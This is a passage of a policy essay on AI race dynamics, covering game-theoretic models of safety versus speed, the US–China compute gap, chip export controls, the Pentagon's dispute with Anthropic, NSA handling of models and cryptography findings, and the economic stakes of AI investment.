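or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. When everyone's skill is public, the best team needs to be only as reckless as its closest rival forces it to be. It chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 therefore leads to a 70% chance of disaster. The paper's formulas give the following risks in five sample cases.

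| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum skill (*μ*) | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | All skills known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. A wider range of skill among them also reduces it, because skimping on safety then has less effect on who wins. Adding teams usually increases the risk. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level, more teams can make the race safer, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win.

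Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, because each has to choose a level of safety for the average case. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and one that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. However, full information is not always worse than partial information, as the last row of the table shows.

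This result depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, applied the model to two states and added luck, so that the weaker state sometimes wins. They found that publishing both states' capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private, except when small leads are very likely to decide the outcome. States that discover a wide gap between them take fewer risks, and this usually outweighs the extra risks taken by states that discover they are close.

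The atomic bomb is a historical example. American scientists worried about the dangers of the project but did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Better intelligence about Germany's progress might have slowed the race.

### More competitors, more danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects the race to AGI. The model is about companies, but much of its logic also applies to states. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the probability of disaster but slows the company down. If the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in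 disaster.

When more than a critical number of companies compete, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Five companies race to build AGI. The winner gains 60 if there is no disaster, but there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs every company 100. The winner's expected value is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100, or −20. But a company that drops out while the other four continue still faces the disaster and expects to lose 50. If it stays in, it has a one in five chance of winning and expects to lose 44, so all five companies stay in. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that such companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

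The most awkward finding for governments is that limiting computing power and other resources could do harm in a market with few competitors. Giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Below the critical number of companies, it also makes AGI safer, because companies use part of the extra resources for precautions. Above that number, it makes AGI more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, ways for a company to commit itself credibly to caution, and a public AGI project that puts safety ahead of speed can each help in some circumstances. But companies are easier to merge than states, and a government-backed AI project that reassured domestic companies could well look like an escalation to other countries.

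The Chicago model implies that if one competitor credibly commits to caution, the others should slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds less benefit in acting alone. Gan models three companies during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate the engineering work behind machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The inputs come from an AI Futures Project scenario in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served the companies' joint interest, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

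Most of the difference in risk between racing and following the common rule comes from the contest for first place. If the risk at full speed is 75%, over 90% of that difference would disappear if the prize no longer depended on who finished first. If the risk at full speed is 25%, 69% would disappear. The share is smaller if the model first makes each company bear the full danger it creates and only then removes the contest. Requiring safety work does much less. Even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall only to 53.6%. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts, but they suggest that safety rules will achieve less than a government hopes if it leaves the prize for speed in place. They also show that companies within a single country would race even without a foreign rival, so China's agreement to slow down would not be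 enough to slow the United States.

### When a leader has reason to wait

In most of these models, each side chooses once and can't respond to the other. The repeated game of Abraham and colleagues is an exception. In one version, both countries hold back on the understanding that if either accelerates, both will do so for good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Both face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If that risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety research is. In between, either can happen, much as in an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

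Pacing can occur even when one side starts ahead. The follower races to close the gap, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The leader is willing to wait because a disaster would destroy its profits too. Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing more likely.

Secrecy makes it harder to slow down. If companies can hide new capabilities until they release them, a party that cheats can build up a longer lead before anyone responds. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that ignorance is safest, but in its model each team chooses its precautions once, so it can only use what it learns about a rival to decide how much risk to take. In a model where the parties can react to each other, they can also use information to make their own restraint conditional on the other side's. Governments that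 want to cooperate need information they can use this way, even if it reveals uncomfortable facts about how close the race is.

Gan offers a more radical way to remove the contest. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But companies would keep some work private and publish late, and foreign rivals would read the results too, so a government worried about China would be hard to persuade.

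### Whether the United States and China are in the same race

In all these models, the competitors want the same prize. American policy fits that assumption fairly well, since the White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stresses national leadership. Chinese policy fits it less well. The State Council announced in 2017 that China should become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is largely about using AI throughout the economy. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be more focused on building frontier models and China on spreading them. A country that mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals gains less from being first, so its *S* is smaller. It might even benefit from letting someone else pay for the most expensive research.

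Some scholars think the AI race is partly a story that could come true if governments believe it. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could be dangerous whether or not one existed, because it encourages haste and discourages cooperation. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little good evidence of a Chinese race for superintelligence, and that American claims about one could help to start it. This could happen as it does in an assurance game, where two governments that both prefer mutual restraint will race if each becomes convinced that the other already is.

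Although the race started with a mistaken belief, Chinese companies do build models that compete with the best American ones. How close they are depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the best models of the two countries only 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The two findings are compatible, because a small difference in test scores can take months to close. They give mixed support to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which forecast that China would probably match American models that year and identified computing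 power as the real American advantage.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They estimated that it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry updated in November 2026, the site has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and should reach the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028.

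Chip production is broader evidence than a single data centre, and it supports the same conclusion. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that the total computing power of Huawei's chips is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. A large part of the problem is Huawei's limited supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

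But Chinese companies also rent foreign computing power over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented power at about a million H100s in 2026, or 12 times the Horinger site, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast may already be out of date, because in November 2026, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Washington and American AI companies moved to cut off rented chips, smuggled chips and the use of American models' output for training. Parekh expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months. China's advantage is electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that its huge expansion of power generation could help narrow the gap.

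### How much delay a leader can afford

With a lead of seven months, the United States could spend several months on safety and still be first. Chinese companies would struggle to overtake it in that time because they are short of chips and would have only weaker American models to copy. The state that is behind may also be cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use the technology unless it catches up.

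The same finding can support the opposite conclusion, since China has been following cautiously and might start racing if a pause let it catch up. The lead is also less secure than the average suggests. It has been as short as four months, and Epoch AI found the same average gap in 2026 between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. A government can't know what its rival has built but not released, so a prudent government would use up only part of the lead it thinks it has.

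Seven months may also improve safety less than people hope. Gan's common rule, by comparison, would add 51 months to the takeoff. In that model, the first month of delay reduces the danger most, and even if all seven months helped as much as the first, they would lower a 75% risk only to about 55%. A leader's spare time is useful, but on these assumptions it can't replace an agreement.

In Gan's full-speed scenario, a pause would do the most good just when it would give up the biggest lead. Progress accelerates so much that half of the capability gains in the 18-month takeoff come in its last three months. A rival three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished, so the leader would give up an enormous advantage by pausing for three months just before the end. But three quarters of the danger also falls in those last months. A government that expects the first superintelligence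 to bring lasting dominance will be very reluctant to pause then, while one that expects most of the benefits to come from years of gradual adoption has much less to lose by arriving a few months late.

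## Military advantage, secrecy and chip exports

The states in these models want to finish first, but unlike real governments, they don't use AI along the way. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Military and intelligence agencies want more capable systems, so a government that slows AI down has to overrule them.

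Governments do accept commercial losses for national security, and they may do so more readily than for AI safety. Security measures usually weaken a rival, while safety measures tend to protect it as well. Suppose a government values a measure at

−*C* + *D* + *wR*

where *C* is what the measure costs at home, *D* is the damage it avoids at home, *R* is the rival's loss and *w* is how much the government values each dollar of that loss. As an invented example, an export ban and a joint safety rule each cost $10 billion and avoid $8 billion of damage at home. The ban also sets the rival back by $20 billion, while the safety rule saves the rival $8 billion. If *w* is 0.25, the ban is worth +$3 billion and the safety rule −$4 billion. A government that did not care about its rival would reject both.

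Scholars of international relations call this a concern for relative gains. A large enough danger can outweigh that concern. If the safety rule saved each country $15 billion, it would be worth $1.25 billion even to this government.

### Chip sales to China

Limits on chip sales to China should be an easy case for putting security before revenue, because they hold back a military rival and much of the loss falls on one very rich company, Nvidia. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In May 2025, Nvidia told investors that a new restriction on its H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, would cost it about $8 billion of sales in one quarter.

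Even so, in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. If H200 sales reached $8 billion a quarter, the government's share would be $2 billion. The export controls were legally binding, but they allowed officials to license such sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau that issues the licenses, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

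TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that Chinese companies could get round the limits by renting time on advanced Nvidia chips abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a separate rule restricting exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Companies would also need licences to ship chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), although Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) had reported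 a 90-day delay.

Security was probably not the only motive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned four days before the rule came out, after news of his affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. US investigators had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024 as part of a search for firms that might be diverting Nvidia chips to China. The *Journal* called the rule "long-awaited" and saw the Huang affair's influence in it. (Nvidia reinstated Huang a week later, NPR reported.)

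The administration was also divided over how to regulate chip sales abroad. Earlier in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relays a CNN report. House Democrats have since asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed investigation.

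The US government accepted a commercial loss for security when it restricted chip exports, loosened some of the restrictions when there was money to be made, and tightened them again during a scandal. If a government can't reliably put security against a specific rival ahead of revenue, it would probably be even less likely to do so for AI safety, which would benefit that rival too.

The controls also leave American companies free to develop AI as fast as they like. The controls may help safety indirectly by lengthening the US lead, but they could also make China less willing to negotiate a joint slowdown, because China would see the US using its advantage to hold it back.

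### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Chip controls restrict a rival, but in late 2025 the Pentagon faced safety limits on its own conduct. It told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed Claude "for all lawful uses". The company already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address.

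In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memo ordering officials to add a term allowing "any lawful use" to every AI contract. One section was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

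Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. Hegseth's formal decision followed on 3 March. Under Secretary Emil Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memo. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here."

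The Pentagon had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged its actions in two courts. In August the California court ruled for the company. The law at issue there covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and the judge found no evidence of such a risk. Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. The judge concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it.

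On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law behind it is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working. The majority held that the law requires no bad motive. Anthropic might have no remote switch, but it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at deception, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying and being blacklisted.

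The label therefore stands for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that in September the Pentagon already expected to have moved all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October.

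The commercial damage did little to slow the government. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but in April the court refused to suspend the label. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

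Hegseth had told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", so the Pentagon also made a sacrifice when it gave Claude up and took on the work of replacing it. But it did so to escape a safety limit, which is the opposite of making a sacrifice for safety.

The Pentagon's best defence is that it objected to a company having a veto, not to the limits themselves. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over his department. Many people who worry about autonomous weapons would agree that elected governments should decide how armies fight. The two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's views on AI safety. One way to settle the question would be to see whether the Pentagon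 writes similar limits into its own binding rules, though Hegseth's January memo went in the other direction.

### Claude Mythos and the secret review of new models

Federal agencies soon wanted Anthropic's next model anyway. On 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump's order, the company announced Project Glasswing, a plan to use the model, Claude Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials from several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together. News outlets reported around that time that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use the model.

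This is weak evidence of restraint, because the government gained early use of a powerful cyber tool without giving anything up. Anthropic shared the model voluntarily, and officials responded with talks about collaboration.

Officials may have more control over other releases. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which he does not name, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) mentions that a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over access to another model, Fable, ended on 30 June.

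If VandeHei is right, the US government already does some of what Amodei proposed in June, when he asked for a power to block unsafe models. Holding back a finished model loses money, so this would be the best evidence in 2026 that the government will accept commercial losses for the sake of caution. But because the blocking is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous, because China might steal it or because they wanted it first. A slowdown China doesn't know about also can't reassure it.

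### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it has two reasons to care about AI that is good at mathematics. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

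In early December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says that it is unclear whether all the companies complied and that intelligence officials feared China would steal the results. The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

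In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies confirmed that researchers at each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause. They defended the research on the grounds that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

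If the reports are accurate, the government asked for a form of pacing, limited to one dangerous ability, without waiting for a law or a treaty. But the request was not binding, and the government would have given up very little by making it. It might even have gained, because a method for breaking encryption is valuable to a code-breaking agency, particularly if only a team it works with has the method.

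The NSA's public warning is better evidence that it put protection first. On 2 December it called the discoveries a significant threat and urged a switch to newer encryption. A joint notice from three federal bodies, by contrast, found no immediate and widespread threat, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes the difference. Foreign governments can read the NSA's warning too, and once they change their encryption, the weaknesses will be much less useful to American spies.

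This kind of pause is also easier to agree to than a general one. Slowing secret research at home keeps the results away from China whether or not China slows down. A general slowdown of frontier AI might let China catch up, so officials could support the first and oppose the second without contradicting themselves.

### A lead in capability as a form of safety

The Pentagon wants to move faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine and expand the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He promised "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A four-star officer would lead the command, which would become the military's twelfth combatant command and open by October 2027 if Congress approves. Each of the armed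 services would create its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). By the end of November an internal memo had set the first deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Defence officials don't accept that this puts advantage before safety. In their view, an army with better AI loses fewer soldiers, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of placing "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives". The argument also applies beyond the battlefield, because a country that leads in AI can deter attacks and find dangerous weaknesses before its enemies do. American companies made the cryptography discoveries first, for example, so the government could warn people before anyone was known to have used them in an attack. If a Chinese laboratory had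 been first, Americans might have learned about the weaknesses only after an attack.

Critics reply that a lead in AI protects a country only from its rivals, not from a system that its own operators can't control. They also argue that error-prone weapons endanger the soldiers who use them as well as civilians. Amodei made a version of this argument to the Pentagon when he said that some uses were beyond what AI could "safely and reliably do".

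A lead can still give a country time to test its systems, but only if the country uses the time for that, and the fastest shift in modern military history would leave little of it. Rivals will probably respond as well. If the creation of a new command led China to rush its own military AI into use, the danger would grow even if every American system worked perfectly.

The command's rules will partly determine how far the critics' fears are justified. Trump and Xi have an understanding on human control of military action, and diplomats in Geneva are discussing rules for autonomous weapons, but Congress could act sooner and more forcefully. The Pentagon needs congressional approval to create the command, and lawmakers could make that approval conditional on independent testing or on a human decision before any lethal strike. If they wrote the condition into law, a later secretary could not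 remove it by memo.

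## Economic growth and the competition for AI investment

Defence ministries want AI for what it can do, while finance ministries also want companies' spending on building it, which immediately raises growth, share prices and tax receipts. If a rule slowed this spending, the economic losses would be visible within months. Companies can also build in another country, or threaten to, so each government worries that strict rules will drive investment abroad without making the world any safer.

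### What the boom adds to American growth

AI spending affects the wider economy in two ways, according to Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute in Washington. Companies pay for data centres and equipment, and hopes of future profit push up share prices, so shareholders feel richer and spend more.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with a simulated one in which the boom never happened. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Yet by the third quarter of 2026, the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Together, the building boom and the rise in share prices had raised GDP by 0.6%, or roughly $200 billion a year, and lowered the unemployment rate by 0.3 percentage points.

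Most of the difference comes from imports. Furman assumes that $75 of every $100 of the extra spending buys foreign goods, mainly computers and communications equipment, which add nothing to American GDP. The boom also arrived when the economy was already near full employment, so part of the extra demand raises interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve add in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that demand for data-centre parts such as memory chips has been strong enough to raise inflation. Home buyers and borrowers might therefore gain a little from a slowdown.

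Politicians usually hear much bigger numbers. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the strength of that figure partly to AI and software investment. After the government's first estimate of 3.4%, President Trump told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well", as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. Investment in computers had grown at a rate of 37.4%, while home building shrank and chip imports held growth back. Much of the later upward revision to investment came from software, mainly because of new data on software prices, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026).

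Furman once gave a far higher figure. According to Reportify's *Most US Growth Now Rides on AI*, he said that AI investment accounted for nearly 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. The two figures measure different things. A share of growth like this one counts what companies spent, usually without subtracting imports or accounting for how the money and workers would have been used without AI. Furman's 2026 estimate of 0.6% does both, and comes to about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year over the roughly two years since the boom began.

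If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, according to the Federal Reserve's model. That would be unwelcome to a government but well short of a recession. The estimate may be too optimistic, though, because the model handles the financial system poorly and can understate the effects of a shock, as Furman warns in *What If?*. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on investment in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, think these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. If a safety rule caused failures on that scale, the damage would spread to lenders and suppliers in ways the model doesn't capture.

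The amount at stake is also growing. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* puts the total cost of the AI buildout at $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. If a government waits to impose limits, more companies, lenders and workers will probably depend on the spending by then.

### Share prices and household wealth

Roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI, and a third of American wealth depends on the same shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The second figure looks too high. Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) estimates that all the shares and mutual funds households own, in every industry, make up 31% of their net worth. If 40% of that depends on AI, the share of household wealth at risk is

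40% × 31% ≈ 12%

or about an eighth. The sum assumes that households own AI companies in the same proportion as the market as a whole. Many do, because their pensions are in index funds. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts*, calculates that someone with $100,000 in a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has $29,000 of it in just five technology companies.

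An eighth of household wealth is still a lot, and politicians saw in November how sharply share prices can fall. On the 3rd, Democrats won the midterm elections, and voters passed most of 41 local ballot measures to slow the building of data centres. Two days later, American shares lost about $3 trillion in value, according to Gioino's *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (2026). The S&P 500 fell by 4.4%, its largest one-day fall since April 2025. Fear of forced pauses in construction was one cause, but AP's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) also cites high borrowing costs and worries about a bubble. Trump blamed the Democrats the same day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026).

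A $3 trillion loss of wealth should reduce spending by a much smaller amount. Econbrowser uses an estimate that Americans cut their spending by about 2.6 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, which implies a fall in consumption of around $80 billion, or 0.4%. A longer decline would do more harm. But a president can see the $3 trillion loss within hours, while nobody publishes a daily figure for the risk of catastrophe.

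Some safety rules would worry investors less than a ban on building data centres. The AI Futures Project's 70% rule, for instance, would keep data centres busy serving customers, but share prices would still fall if they were based on expected profits from future models.

In terms of this year's output and jobs, the stake is smaller than politicians tend to assume, but it is harder to call small over a decade. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had little effect on overall productivity so far, but they think large and lasting effects are likely. A slowdown would delay those gains, so a government that expected them would have good reason to hesitate. However, AI's present boost to GDP is less than a tenth of the average safety spending recommended in Jones's model when run with random values, which was 8.1% of GDP.

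### Taxes and government shareholdings

Federal taxes equal about 17% of American GDP. If receipts rise in proportion to output, an extra $200 billion of GDP would bring in around $34 billion a year, plus any tax on share gains. That is small compared with a federal deficit of well over $1 trillion, but the government could acquire a more direct financial interest in AI. It has already claimed a 25% cut of some chip sales to China.

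In June 2026 Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In July, Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by then, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

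Supporters see a public stake as a way to share the wealth from AI. But Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that it creates a conflict of interest for the regulator. If the government owned 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cost the treasury $5 billion on paper. That is a modest sum by federal standards. The larger worry is that officials would start to treat the company's success as their own, and that competitors without a government shareholder would doubt the rules were fair.

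### How companies and governments play each other

*AI regulation* (2025), by the legal scholars Lancieri and Bechtold and the computer scientist Edelson, uses a game to describe how companies can respond to rules they dislike. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. In the last step, companies can leave the market.

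Suppose a company earns $100 million a year in a country, and complying with a new law would cost it $30 million. If the expected penalty for evading the law is only $10 million, the company evades it. If stricter enforcement raises the expected penalty to $50 million, complying becomes cheaper. But if complying cost $120 million and evading cost $110 million, the company would lose money either way and would leave the country. A government that expects companies to leave may weaken the law or decide not to pass it.

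Lancieri and colleagues then add other countries. Governments compete for AI companies, and companies play them off against one another. Suppose a safety rule is worth $5 billion to each of two countries, but a country that adopts it alone loses $8 billion of investment to the other, leaving it $3 billion worse off. If both adopt the rule, each gains $5 billion, but either could get $8 billion instead by dropping it. Neither adopts it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If only $3 billion of investment would move, each country would adopt the rule whatever the other did.

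The decision therefore depends heavily on how much investment would really leave, and companies have good reason to exaggerate. If the neighbouring country has no rule, a government facing the $8 billion threat should go ahead with its rule as long as it thinks there is less than a 63% chance (5 ÷ 8) that the company means it. Ministers rarely know that chance, and they will get the blame if a data centre goes elsewhere.

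A company's threat to move abroad is also weaker against some laws than others. A law that covers every model sold in a country applies to foreign companies too, so a company can escape it only by giving up its customers there. A limit on training may apply only where the computers are, so a company could avoid it by training in another country. Competition for investment is therefore more likely to weaken limits on the pace of training than requirements to test models before release, unless a government also bars the sale of models trained elsewhere without the same limits.

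Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results for the world:

- Countries keep different rules and put up with some evasion.
- Governments agree on common rules, as competition authorities have partly done for mergers.
- One large market sets the standard for everyone, as when Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide because the EU required them. This is often called the Brussels effect.
- Each country insists on its own system, and companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

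They expected something close to the last of these in 2025, with cooperation only among countries that shared interests. They thought common global rules and a Brussels effect for AI were unlikely, and saw Trump's order of January 2025, which cancelled several safety measures, as an invitation to companies to move to the United States. However, their model doesn't include catastrophes, and it treats regulation as protection for a country's own citizens. When harm crosses borders, the free-rider problem should make the pressure towards weak rules stronger than the model implies.

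### The European Union delays its rules

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers, must manage risks, check the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. Separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

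In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said there would be no pause. But in November it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

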